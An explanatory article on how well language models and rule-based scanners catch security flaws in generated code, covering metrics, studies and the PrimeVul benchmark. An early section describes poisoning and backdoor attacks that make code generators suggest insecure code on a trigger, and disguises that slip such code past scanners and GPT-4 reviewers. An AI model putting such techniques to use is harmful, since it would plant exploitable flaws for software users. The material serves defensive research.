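# How accurately language models review generated code for security flaws

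## Insecure code suggestions and the models that review them

A code generator is a language model that writes programs or completes ones that a person has begun. Programmers use generators in their editors, to propose the next line or the rest of a function, and as agents that write whole applications. Most of the code they propose runs, but some of it also contains a security flaw, a weakness that an outsider can exploit to steal data or take over an account. Code that does what the programmer requested but contains such a flaw is called an *insecure suggestion*.

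Many insecure suggestions are accidental, because generators learn from public code, which contains mistakes. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024), a literature review whose 2026 version covers 102 studies, lists 21 that catalogued flaws in generated code. Seventeen of those 21 found injection flaws, in which a program treats untrusted input as instructions. An attacker can also cause insecure suggestions deliberately by placing crafted examples in the training data, a technique called *poisoning*.

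One proposed safeguard is to have a second language model, the *reviewer*, judge whether the code contains a security flaw. Its usefulness depends on how accurate it is and whether it misses the same flaws that the generator writes.

### How a generator comes to prefer one version

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, appends it and repeats until the line or function is complete. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song et al., 2020) contrasts this with older completion tools, which used the program's structure to work out which names could legally come next. A neural model ranks the candidates by what programmers usually write there, as learned from thousands of public repositories. Its training rewards correctly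 predicting the next token, whether or not the code is safe.

Take a small website written in Python with Flask, a popular web framework. The site has a profile page, and the visitor's name arrives as part of the web address. The page itself is a template, an HTML file with gaps such as `{{ username }}` that a library called Jinja fills in. The programmer writes the first lines of the function and the generator completes it. A safe completion looks like this:

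```python
@app.route("/profile")
def profile():
    username = request.args.get("username")
    return render_template("profile.html", username=username)
```

An insecure one does the same job by another route:

```python
@app.route("/profile")
def profile():
    username = request.args.get("username")
    with open("templates/profile.html") as f:
        return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(username=username)
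```

Both versions read the same parameter, fill the same template and return a page. For a visitor named Ana, the two pages are identical, so both versions pass a test that checks for her greeting.

The two versions differ in *escaping*, which replaces characters that have a meaning in HTML, such as `<` and `&`, with codes that only display them. According to *Templates*, a page of Flask's documentation, `render_template()` escapes automatically for templates whose names end in `.html` and a few similar endings. The insecure version calls Jinja directly, and the `Template` constructor defaults to `autoescape=False`, according to Jinja's *API*. If the "name" in the address is a script between `<script>` tags, the safe version shows the script as text, while the insecure version passes it on intact and the visitor's browser runs it.

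Neither function sets escaping explicitly, so a reader has to know the defaults of two libraries to tell which one is safe, and Jinja's maintainers say that theirs will most likely change. Even experienced programmers make mistakes here. Willison (2020) writes in *Turning on Jinja autoescaping when using Template() directly* that he frequently gets caught out by the default. He fixes it by adding one argument, `autoescape=True`, so a safe third version of the profile page could look almost exactly like the insecure one.

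The flaw in the profile example is cross-site scripting, listed as CWE-79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software weakness hosted by the non-profit MITRE. It occurs when a program fails to neutralise input that a user controls before placing it in a web page that other people receive. In the example, an attacker would send a victim a link with a script in the `username` parameter, and the victim's browser would run the script as if the site had written it. This can expose the cookies that keep the victim logged in and, at worst, give the attacker control of the account. A separate register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists individual known vulnerabilities. A cross-site scripting flaw in a particular product would have its own CVE number, and analysts would map that record to CWE-79.

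A generator trained on clean data normally suggests `render_template()`, because programmers overwhelmingly use it. For *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues searched 18,310 public repositories and found the insecure call only seven times, while 1,345 files in just one portion of that collection used the safe one. Before poisoning, the small model they tested never produced the insecure call on their test prompts.

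Poisoning changes those odds, because if enough training files show the insecure call where programmers usually write `render_template()`, the model learns to associate that setting with the insecure call. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of the attack in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. In plain poisoning, anyone who writes a function of the relevant kind may receive the insecure version. In a *backdoor*, the model suggests the insecure version only when the input also contains a *trigger*, a feature the attacker chose, such as a certain comment. Without the trigger, the model still suggests `render_template()`, so a tester who does not know the trigger sees nothing odd.

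Research on poisoned code completion began with Schuster and colleagues in 2020. They made completion models recommend ECB, an encryption mode that leaves repeated blocks of a message recognisable. In a model built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the chance that ECB was the top suggestion rose from 0% to 100%. A narrower attack, aimed at one project's files, raised the chance to 73% in those files and left it near zero elsewhere. Aghakhani and colleagues then attacked models that write longer stretches of code. With 160 poisoned files among 80,000, between 20% and 42% of the test prompts drew at least one insecure completion in ten tries, depending on the attack, and the best-hidden attack had the lowest rate. Yan and colleagues describe a later attack, CodeBreaker, which disguised the insecure code itself so that scanners and GPT-4 overlooked it. Yan and colleagues also reproduced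 the whole series of attacks on newer models of up to 34 billion parameters. These experiments establish that a small share of bad data is enough to make a model suggest insecure code, but they do not measure how often anyone tries this outside a laboratory.

### What a scanner does and what a reviewer does

Automatic checks for such flaws are older than language models. A *rule-based scanner*, such as Semgrep or GitHub's CodeQL, examines source code without running it and reports each place where a written rule applies. The simplest rules are patterns. Semgrep's *direct-use-of-jinja2* rule lists a handful of them, including one where the program creates a template with `jinja2.Template(...)` and then renders it. The rule flags the insecure profile page but not the safe one. When Aghakhani and colleagues ran it on training files that contained the insecure call undisguised, it found every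 one.

However, the rule doesn't check whether escaping is on. It also flags an example, published with the rule, that sets up Jinja with escaping enabled. Semgrep labels the rule's confidence low and advises Flask programmers to ban direct use of Jinja altogether. The extra findings make some sense under that policy, but as a report of a vulnerability, a finding on the escaped version is a false alarm. GitHub's CodeQL query for the same weakness, *Jinja2 templating with autoescape=False*, focuses on the escaping setting instead, but GitHub still rates its precision only medium.

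More elaborate rules follow data through the program. GitHub's beginner tutorial *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* (2023) defines a *source* as a point where data enters and a *sink* as an operation that becomes dangerous if untrusted data reaches it. The source on the profile page is `request.args.get("username")`, the same expression that GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) uses as its example. The scanner marks the value from the source as tainted and follows it through assignments and function calls. If the value reaches a sink without passing through a *sanitizer*, a step that makes the data harmless, the scanner reports a finding, as Semgrep's documentation explains. On the profile page, the sanitizer is escaping, and the sink is the rendering of the page sent back to the browser.

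CodeQL does this by turning the program into a database and then running queries against it, according to GitHub. A query can follow data within one function or across the entire program, and GitHub notes that the wider search usually takes more time and computing power. The scanner reports only the kinds of flaw that someone has written a rule for, and its results depend on whether that person listed the right sources and sinks.

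A reviewer receives code and an instruction, such as to decide whether a function contains a vulnerability, and generates its reply token by token, just as a generator writes code. It has no list of fixed patterns, which would give the same answer every time. The reply normally includes a verdict, a type of flaw and an explanation. For the insecure profile page, a correct reply would be that the code is vulnerable to CWE-79 because the `username` parameter reaches the page unescaped when the program calls `jinja2.Template` with its default settings. Commercial reviewers return more detail. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the guide to a product that scans whole codebases, lists a severity rating, the file and line range, an account of how an attacker would reach the flaw, and guidance on the repair. The guide also warns that two scans of the same code can produce different results, because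 the model adapts its analysis on each run.

The wording of the instruction can also affect whether a model finds a flaw. Yan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on insecure code that GPT-4 had rewritten to evade scanners. An open instruction asked the model to report up to three vulnerabilities, if there were any. A specific instruction named the actual flaw and asked whether the code contained it. On ten disguised versions of the Jinja call, GPT-4 found one with the open instruction and two with the specific one. GPT-5 mini found four and then ten, while GPT-5.4, the newest of the three, found all ten with both. Ten samples of one flaw are few, but GPT-5 mini's improvement suggests that a model may be able to recognise a flaw it does not report unprompted. The specific instruction is useful only to someone who already suspects that flaw.

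### Where a reviewer can stand

A reviewer can work at three points between the training data and the finished software. At the first, it filters the training data by reading each file before the generator learns from it, much as Aghakhani and colleagues did with the Semgrep rule. This would protect every later user of the generator, but the volume of data is enormous, and the poisoned files in the later attacks were designed to look harmless to scanners.

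A reviewer can also check each suggestion as it is written, or soon afterwards when a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes a tool that runs on every new pull request, filters out known issues and comments on the lines where it finds possible flaws. The reviewer only has to notice the insecure call in the profile page, whether it came from poisoning, an ordinary bad habit in the training data or the programmer. The programmer then has to act on the comment.

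The last place to use a reviewer is in auditing a finished code generator. Yan and colleagues do this by prompting it with harmless tasks and having a reviewer judge the code that keeps recurring.

### Counting a reviewer's errors

A reviewer can fail by passing vulnerable code or by flagging safe code. In a hypothetical example, it reads 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 contain a flaw.

| | Flagged by the reviewer | Passed by the reviewer | Total |
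|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 items, 50 of them vulnerable, and flags 40 of the vulnerable items and 95 of the safe ones. *Recall* is the share of vulnerable items that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe items that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are vulnerable, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are vulnerable, here 5%. Many papers also give an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, here 0.43.

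Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is misleading when flaws are rare. The reviewer in the table is right 895 times in 1,000, while a reviewer that passed everything would be right 950 times but catch no flaws. A reviewer that flagged everything would have perfect recall, which is one reason PrimeVul, a benchmark of single functions, also scores reviewers on vulnerable functions paired with their repaired versions. All 300 code samples in Yan and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI models contained a flaw, so the scores measure recall but not the false positive rate.

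Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the reviewer:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The same reviewer's precision rises from 30% to 89% on a test set in which half of the items are vulnerable, although the reviewer itself has not improved. Precision falls sharply when it screens training data in which few files are poisoned. In Aghakhani and colleagues' main experiment, 160 of 80,000 files (0.2%) were poisoned. If all the other files were safe, a reviewer with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag 128 poisoned files and 7,984 harmless ones, a precision of 1.6%. Somebody would have to check about 63 flagged files to find each poisoned one, or else discard a tenth of the clean training data, and 32 poisoned files would still get through.

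## What reviewers catch that rule-based scanners miss

Researchers usually test whether generated code is secure by running a scanner on it. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) lists nine papers on the subject from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight of them relied on static analysis tools, and four of those eight included no manual check. A scanner alone cannot show what a reviewer would add, because code counts as secure when the scanner misses its flaws. For a fair comparison, each sample needs to be checked independently, for example by a person who reads the code or with a working exploit.

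### Why similar totals can hide disagreement

Firouzi and Ghafari had 1,080 code samples manually checked for security flaws. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote ten samples for each of 108 programming tasks, criticising and revising its own code along the way. Each task creates an opportunity for one particular type of flaw. One person checked every sample for that flaw, and a second independently checked one sample per task. Their agreement was very high. The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure, while the scanners Semgrep and CodeQL passed 60% and 80%, respectively.

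Going by the totals, Semgrep looks almost perfect. Sample by sample, however, its verdict matched the human one only 65% of the time, and CodeQL's matched 61% of the time. The totals hide this because a missed flaw adds one sample to the secure pile and a false alarm takes one away. Semgrep had a recall of 54% and a precision of 52%, which works out roughly as follows:

| | Flagged by Semgrep | Passed by Semgrep | Total |
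|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 227 | 194 | 421 |
| Secure | 210 | 449 | 659 |
| Total | 437 | 643 | 1,080 |

About 194 missed flaws and 210 false alarms nearly cancel out in the total number of flaws reported. The published recall and precision imply that Semgrep matched the human verdict in 63% of cases and CodeQL in 68%, although the published figures don't fit together exactly. A tool that passed every sample would have matched it in 61%.

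CodeQL flagged fewer samples, but its flags were right more often, with a recall of 34% and a precision of 67%. Both scanners flagged the same 30% of the vulnerable samples, which implies that at least one flagged about 58% and neither flagged the other 42%. A reviewer could help most with that 42%. The human labels cover only the flaw that each task invites, so some of the "secure" samples may contain other flaws.

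Firouzi and Ghafari describe one flaw that GPT-4o found only after a hint, though they did not score the model as a reviewer. The code redirected visitors to another page and was supposed to allow only addresses on a trusted domain. An attacker could bypass the check by writing the trusted domain before an @ sign and a hostile domain after it, since browsers go to the domain after the sign. GPT-4o frequently presented this code as secure, and neither scanner flagged it. When the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, the model found the weakness and fixed it. A hint helped GPT-5 mini in the same way in Yan and colleagues' test.

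The same pattern appears, more weakly, when the model criticizes its own code. When it named particular calls, lines or weaknesses, 64% of the resulting samples were secure, compared with 56% when it gave general advice such as "sanitize inputs". This doesn't prove that specific criticism made the code safer, because the model may have given more specific criticism on tasks it already handled well.

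How much a scanner misses depends heavily on its rules. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of which came from earlier benchmarks and were fitted to those benchmarks' test scenarios. CodeQL's results matched manual inspection on 37 of 40 samples, with a precision of 95.0% and a recall of 90.5%. The recall is probably overstated, because half of the 40 samples were ones CodeQL had flagged. If CodeQL passes most code in practice, the flaws it misses would make up a larger share of all flaws than they did in this check.

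In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used SecEvalPlus, a benchmark that judges programs by running security tests. Semgrep and Bandit, a Python scanner, flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. Many of the weaknesses in the benchmark have no typical code pattern for a scanner to match.

Lunghi and colleagues also found that code can raise fewer scanner alerts without becoming safer. They gave scanner alerts to three generators on RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because scanners flag the solutions. In all 12 comparisons, significantly more of the programs worked and raised no alerts. They also had the code checked by a language model whose judgments they had validated against human ones, and this check confirmed a significant security gain in only two comparisons.

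### An overflow that depends on the value of n

Some flaws are hard for a scanner because the dangerous code and the safe code can share the same line. A common example in C is a function that reserves memory for a list of numbers:

```c
int *read_numbers(uint32_t n) {
    int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
    for (uint32_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = read_next();
    return buf;
}
```

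The function `malloc` reserves a given number of bytes, and an `int` normally takes four, so the program correctly reserves 40 bytes for ten numbers. On a 32-bit system, though, the largest size the program can express is 4,294,967,295. If `n` is 1,073,741,825, the multiplication should give 4,294,967,300. That is too large, so the count starts again from zero and the result is 4. The program reserves room for one number and then tries to write more than a billion, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. This is an integer overflow (CWE-190), and an attacker who controls `n` may be able to crash the program or take it over.

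A safe version needs one extra line before the `malloc` call:

```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) return NULL;
```

A pattern that looks only for the `malloc` line matches both versions. A more careful rule could look for an unchecked multiplication, but it would also flag programs in which `n` is never large. Tracking the data may not help either, because CodeQL's overflow queries generally look for a path from a known source of untrusted data, and in a short generated function `n` is often a parameter with no sign of where it comes from.

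In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested six scanners on flaws of this kind. They collected 250 programs from five models and analysed them with a tool called COBALT, which uses patterns to find suspicious places, then passes the arithmetic to Z3, a constraint solver that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. For the example above, the condition is that `n` times four, after wrapping, is smaller than `n`. Z3 can return 1,073,741,825, which proves that the overflow is possible.

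COBALT proved 90 flaws this way, 68 in C programs and 22 in Python. The six scanners together missed 88 of them and caught the other two only because Semgrep has a rule against `strcat`, an unsafe text function that happened to appear in the same code. CodeQL found none of the 90, but the models that had written the code recognised 70 of 89 when asked to review it.

Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, and COBALT is their analyser, so they have a commercial interest in its competitors doing badly. The study design also favours COBALT, because COBALT was used to select the 90 flaws. It therefore could not miss any of them, and any flaw that only a competitor found would be excluded.

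Z3 also proved only that some value of `n` causes an overflow under 32-bit arithmetic, not that an attacker can supply that value, so the flaw may not be exploitable. On a typical 64-bit system, the multiplication in the example would not wrap, and the program would just request about four gigabytes of memory. Blain and Noiseux did run seven selected findings from their wider study, and six produced real faults, including memory errors in C and a working SQL injection. They attribute CodeQL's misses to overflow in `malloc` calculations, but that cannot account for the 22 Python programs, which don't allocate memory that way.

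The result is good evidence that standard scanner rules miss unchecked arithmetic in C, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that scanners cannot detect it, because COBALT's first step is itself a pattern search.

### Flaws that scanners helped to select

Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, compared scanners and reviewers on code from real conversations. They took 2,315 snippets in C, C++ and C# from DevGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that programmers had shared online, and ran four scanners on them. From the files with at least one alert they chose 114, and manual inspection confirmed 56 flaws in 48 of these. In September 2025 they told three models to find and fix the security issues in each file. The paper's detection tables give these totals:

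| Tool | Flaws found, of 56 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 44 |
| Flawfinder | 25 |
| Snyk | 17 |
| Semgrep | 14 |
| Cppcheck | 9 |

Each model found far more of the 56 flaws than any single scanner did. But the study included a flaw only if at least one of its four scanners had flagged it, so the scanners together found all 56, and the study cannot measure what they miss. A team that replaced all four scanners with one of these models would have missed between 10 and 12 of the flaws. All three models missed the same six. Two of those were path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and three of the four scanners had flagged both.

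The table also leaves out false alarms. The models reported extra problems in every file, and the researchers did not check whether these were real. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each reported four weaknesses in a snippet that consisted of a single line writing a fixed message to a log. The instruction that the models "must find security issues" may have encouraged these extra reports.

When the same researchers tested GPT-4o in October 2024, it found 18 of 32 flaws, or 56%. The later models found about 80% of a different set. On the 28 flaws that appear in both rounds, GPT-4o found 16 and the later models found between 21 and 23, so the improvement does not come only from the change of test set. Some of it may come from memory rather than skill, since the conversations and an early version of the paper were online before the second test. Of the 56 flaws, 25 were in code written by people. On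 the 31 in generated code, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 found 26 each and GPT-5 found 23.

### Flaws in code that scanners passed

A better way to measure what a reviewer adds is to start with the code that scanners pass. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets. The scanners found nothing in 654 of them. The researchers gave these to gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, which could look up the official definition of each weakness. It reviewed every sample five times, and a finding counted only if it appeared in at least three reviews.

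The reviewer reported 394 possible flaws in 235 files. A second agent, built on the same model, then tried to write and run an exploit for each one in an isolated environment. It confirmed or partly confirmed flaws in 95 files, 14.5% of the files that both scanners had passed. The confirmed flaws often included CWE-338, using predictable random numbers where security depends on them, and CWE-916, storing passwords with a hash so quick to compute that the passwords are easy to guess by brute force. Neither scanner flagged these types.

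These 95 files are the most direct evidence here that a reviewer can find flaws that scanners miss. The reviewer's recall can't be calculated from them, because nobody tried to attack the 419 files in which it found nothing. The 140 unconfirmed files may include real flaws that the small model failed to exploit. The same model also judged whether the exploits had worked, so it could have repeated its own mistakes.

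The rate also varied with the kind of code. The agent confirmed 33.7% of the possible flaws in RedCode, a collection of risky scenarios for coding agents, and 28.6% in CyberNative, whose vulnerable examples came from a language model. It confirmed only 5.4% in SecurityEval, a curated benchmark. All three datasets concentrate on security problems, so the 14.5% figure is weak evidence of how often code from an ordinary coding assistant would pass a scanner and still be exploitable.

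The advantage shrinks on long, human-written files. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used 534 files from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source projects, in which human reviewers had pointed out security defects. Half had more than 815 lines. DeepSeek-R1, the best of seven models, gave a useful report of the known defect in about 12% of the files it could process. The scanners did so in at most 1.2%. Part of their difficulty was that each file came without the rest of the project. Many of the defects were also race conditions, which depend on the order in which parts of a program run, and that order is hard to determine without running the program.

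### Which types of flaw reviewers recognise

An overall detection rate can hide large differences between types of flaw. In *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?*, Sabir, Liu and colleagues (2026) used their new test framework, Multi-LLMSecCodeEval, to compare GPT-3.5, Llama 3, CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B as reviewers of 106 labelled snippets in C and Python. All four models were old by 2026, and the snippets came from an existing benchmark rather than from a code-generating model.

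GPT-3.5 did best on SQL injection, in which untrusted input becomes part of a database command, and CodeLlama did best on cross-site scripting. When a flag from any of the four models counted, the group caught every example of both. But this method found only 42% of all the flaws, and only 16% of its flags were correct. Majority voting raised the share of correct flags to about 51%.

No method of combining the models worked well for integer overflows, out-of-bounds writes, or null pointer dereferences. These errors tend to depend on what values a variable can take, as in the `malloc` example, whereas an injection flaw often shows up as untrusted text in an obviously sensitive call.

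Newer models may have closed part of this gap. In Belozerov and colleagues' set, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found both integer overflows and all seven race conditions, but none found either of the two unchecked array indexes. There are too few cases to rank types of flaw, but they suggest that the results for GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries do not apply to later models.

The older reviewers also rarely named the flaw correctly. GPT-3.5 gave the exact CWE in 31 of the 106 cases (29.2%), Llama 3 in 25.5%, CodeLlama in 20.8% and Mistral in none. If a related type counts as correct, Llama 3 scores 63.2% and GPT-3.5 scores 60.4%. Some of these mismatches are minor, such as choosing a broad category instead of a narrower one, but the models also confused cross-site scripting with SQL injection, which requires a different repair. A programmer who follows the wrong label could protect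 the database and leave the web page open to attack. Studies that accept any warning as a detection will therefore report higher scores than studies that require the right type.

The flaws in all these comparisons were accidental or plain test examples, and none were written to escape a reviewer. Yan and colleagues report that deliberately disguised flaws have passed both scanners and GPT-4-generation reviewers, so the detection rates above may not hold for poisoned code.

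## PrimeVul and how it scores a reviewer

The comparisons above mostly counted the flaws a reviewer found and rarely measured how often it flagged safe code. Measuring both requires a large set of reliably labeled functions, most of them safe, as in real software. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, built such a set, PrimeVul, from open-source C and C++ projects. They also scored reviewers on each vulnerable function together with its repaired version. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) calls the resulting measure, pair accuracy, the most prominent in the field.

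### How a repair becomes a label

Labelling hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would cost too much, so most dataset builders infer the labels from commits (recorded sets of changes) that fixed a known vulnerability in an open-source project. For each function a commit changed, they label the old version vulnerable and the new version safe. They also label functions the commit left unchanged as safe. Four widely used datasets, BigVul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul, were all labelled this way.

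The method mislabels functions when a commit changes more than the faulty code. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a case from zstd, Facebook's compression library. The fix for the vulnerability CVE-2019-11922 changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. In three of them, the commit only added logging calls. The flaw was in the fourth, which wrote to the output buffer without checking whether any room was left. A model trained on these labels learns from three false examples and one true one. A reviewer tested on them would lose marks for correctly passing the three mislabeled functions.

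Ding and colleagues checked how common such errors were, partly by hand and partly from earlier work. They also looked for test functions that a model could already have seen in training:

| Dataset | Vulnerable labels that were correct | Vulnerable test functions copied from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE | 24% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | 25% | 12.7% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | not measured |
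| CrossVul | 47.8% | not measured |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |
| SVEN | 94% | not measured |

The 25% for BigVul comes from *DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name. Its percentages imply a sample of only 32 BigVul functions, of which 8 were truly vulnerable and 16 had nothing to do with a vulnerability. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 42%, and larger checks came out near the top of that range. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) checked 100 functions by hand and confirmed that 39 were vulnerable. Zhang and Chen had an AI agent run the code of all 10,900 functions that BigVul lists as vulnerable and try to trigger a flaw in each. The agent confirmed 40%, rejected 43% and left the rest unresolved. BigVul's labels are therefore poor, though probably somewhat more accurate than the 25% suggests.

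The figures also depend on what counts as a vulnerable function. An earlier team judged 80% of sampled CodeXGLUE labels correct, while Ding and colleagues found 24% correct. The earlier team accepted functions that only call a vulnerable one, but Ding and colleagues required the function to be a security risk on its own. Ding and colleagues' definition suits a test in which the reviewer sees only one function. Almost all of SVEN's labels meet it because people verified them by hand, but SVEN has only 803 vulnerable functions and covers nine types of weakness.

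Wrong labels can raise a detector's score as well as lower it. Zhang and Chen trained a detector called LineVul on BigVul's original labels, then scored the same predictions against both the original and the corrected labels. Its flags were correct 91% of the time under the original labels but only 47% under the corrected ones. The second test also left out functions whose labels remained unresolved. LineVul had apparently learned to recognise the kinds of function labelled vulnerable in BigVul, including many with no flaw that the agent could trigger.

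Copied functions inflate scores in a simpler way, because a model can remember the answer. Ding and colleagues looked for copies by removing spaces and line breaks and searching for identical text. DiverseVul had already removed duplicates, but it compared functions without removing the spacing, so it missed reformatted copies.

Most researchers had also split their data into training and test sets at random. A model could then train on the repaired version of a function and be tested on the older, vulnerable version. It could also train on one function from a commit and be tested on another that the same developer had repaired in the same way. In real use, a reviewer can learn only from code written before the code it reviews.

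### Two stricter labelling rules

To build PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues merged the security commits from BigVul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul and removed the duplicates. They then labelled a function vulnerable only if it met at least one of two rules:

- **OneFunc:** the function is the only one that the security commit changed.
- **NVDCheck:** the vulnerability's entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where experts describe each CVE, mentions the function by name. It is also enough if the entry mentions the file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

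OneFunc would exclude all four zstd functions, including the one with the real flaw, because the commit changed more than one function. If no function in a commit met either rule, Ding and colleagues dropped the whole commit. The rules make the labels more accurate but leave out some real flaws, and they favour flaws that a developer could repair inside a single function. Those are probably easier to judge in isolation than flaws that involve several parts of a program.

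Three of the researchers, one a senior security expert, checked 50 functions from each rule and decided by majority vote. They judged 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NVDCheck labels correct. Zhang and Chen's agent later ran 6,004 of the functions labeled vulnerable in PrimeVul and confirmed 92.2%. To confirm a function, the agent had to trigger a real defect in it, though not necessarily the one in the CVE record, and did not have to show that an attacker could reach it. Zhang and Chen reviewed 100 of those confirmations without seeing the agent's verdicts and supported 91. The labels are clearly much more accurate than BigVul's, though perhaps one in ten is still wrong.

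PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions from 755 projects, covering 140 types of weakness. The benign functions are repaired versions of the vulnerable ones and functions that the repairing commits left unchanged. Ding and colleagues checked samples of the vulnerable labels but not the benign ones, so some "benign" functions may contain unreported flaws. Correctly flagging such a flaw would count as a false positive.

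They then sorted the functions by the date of the commit, keeping functions from the same commit together:

| Part | Vulnerable | Benign | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (oldest 80%) | 5,574 | 178,853 | 4,354 |
| Validation (next 10%) | 699 | 24,731 | 562 |
| Test (newest 10%) | 695 | 25,216 | 564 |

Each pair consists of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. Some vulnerable functions have no partner, for instance because the developer deleted the function instead of repairing it.

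Splitting PrimeVul by date prevents a model trained on it from learning from later code. The split doesn't protect against earlier exposure in a general model such as GPT-4, which may have seen the public repositories, including the fixes, during its original training. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) could not rule out such exposure for any of the public benchmarks it used, including PrimeVul.

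The size of the test set also varies between papers. A later release of PrimeVul contains only the vulnerabilities for which the researchers could retrieve details such as the project and the CVE description, according to the project's code repository (DLVulDet's *PrimeVul*, 2024). This is probably why newer papers, such as *AEGIS* (2026), test on 435 pairs instead of 564.

### Why 97% accuracy is a poor result

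The test set contains 25,911 functions, of which 695 (2.7%) are vulnerable, so a reviewer that called every function safe would be 97.3% accurate. Ding and colleagues trained five models on BigVul and again on PrimeVul, then tested all ten versions on PrimeVul. All ten were less accurate than that reviewer, scoring between 96.65% and 97.27%.

Security researchers had met this problem before. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that a system for detecting intruders on a network needs a very low false alarm rate to be effective. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea how low that rate must be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events, but warns that they too can mislead if attacks make up an unrealistically large share of the test set.

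The F1 score has the same weakness. In a test set of pairs, half of the functions are vulnerable. *AEGIS* points out that a reviewer that flags all of them gets an F1 score of 0.67, with a false positive rate of 100%. Ding and colleagues add that F1 combines missed flaws and false alarms into one penalty, which hides the difference that matters to a programmer who has to read the alarms.

Their alternative, the *Vulnerability Detection Score* (VD-S), fixes the false positive rate and measures what the reviewer misses:

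VD-S = share of vulnerable functions missed when the reviewer flags at most 0.5% of safe functions

To calculate VD-S, the researchers have the model give each function a number for how likely it is to be vulnerable. They set the threshold for a flag so that no more than 0.5% of the safe functions lie above it, which allows 126 false alarms on PrimeVul's test set. VD-S is the percentage of vulnerable functions that fall below the threshold, so lower is better. A model that assigned its numbers at random would have a VD-S of about 99.5%, because it would catch only one vulnerable function in 200.

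A team with more time to read alarms could set the 0.5% limit higher. VD-S also requires a graded score. The five trained models produce one because they are *classifiers*, existing code models that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to output a probability and no explanation. A reviewer that only answers yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so it has a single recall and a single false positive rate.

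### Judging a function and its repair together

A reviewer can have a low false positive rate on ordinary code without understanding the flaws, because it may have learned only that functions which handle memory or parse files are often vulnerable. A pair like the two `malloc` functions in the previous section is a better test, because the reviewer has to notice the one added line and see what it prevents. Poisoned suggestions pose much the same problem, since the insecure profile page also closely resembles a safe one.

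Ding and colleagues show the reviewer both versions separately and record one of four outcomes for the pair:

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| P-C (correct) | flagged | passed |
| P-V (both called vulnerable) | flagged | flagged |
| P-B (both called benign) | passed | passed |
| P-R (reversed) | passed | flagged |

Every pair has exactly one outcome, so the four shares add up to 100%. They also contain the reviewer's recall and false positive rate on the paired functions, which the paper does not list. The reviewer catches the vulnerable version in the P-C and P-V pairs, and it wrongly flags the repaired version in the P-V and P-R pairs. Therefore:

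recall = P-C + P-V

false positive rate = P-V + P-R

recall − false positive rate = P-C − P-R

P-V cancels out of the last line because flagging both versions raises recall and false alarms equally. The difference between recall and false alarms is zero for any reviewer whose flags are unrelated to the repair, whether it flags everything, nothing or a random half. *AEGIS* reports this difference as a separate measure, VP-S.

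### StarCoder2 on old and new data

The best-known result is for StarCoder2, an open code model with 7 billion parameters. After training on BigVul, it had an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul's test set, the highest of the five models, but 3.09% on PrimeVul.

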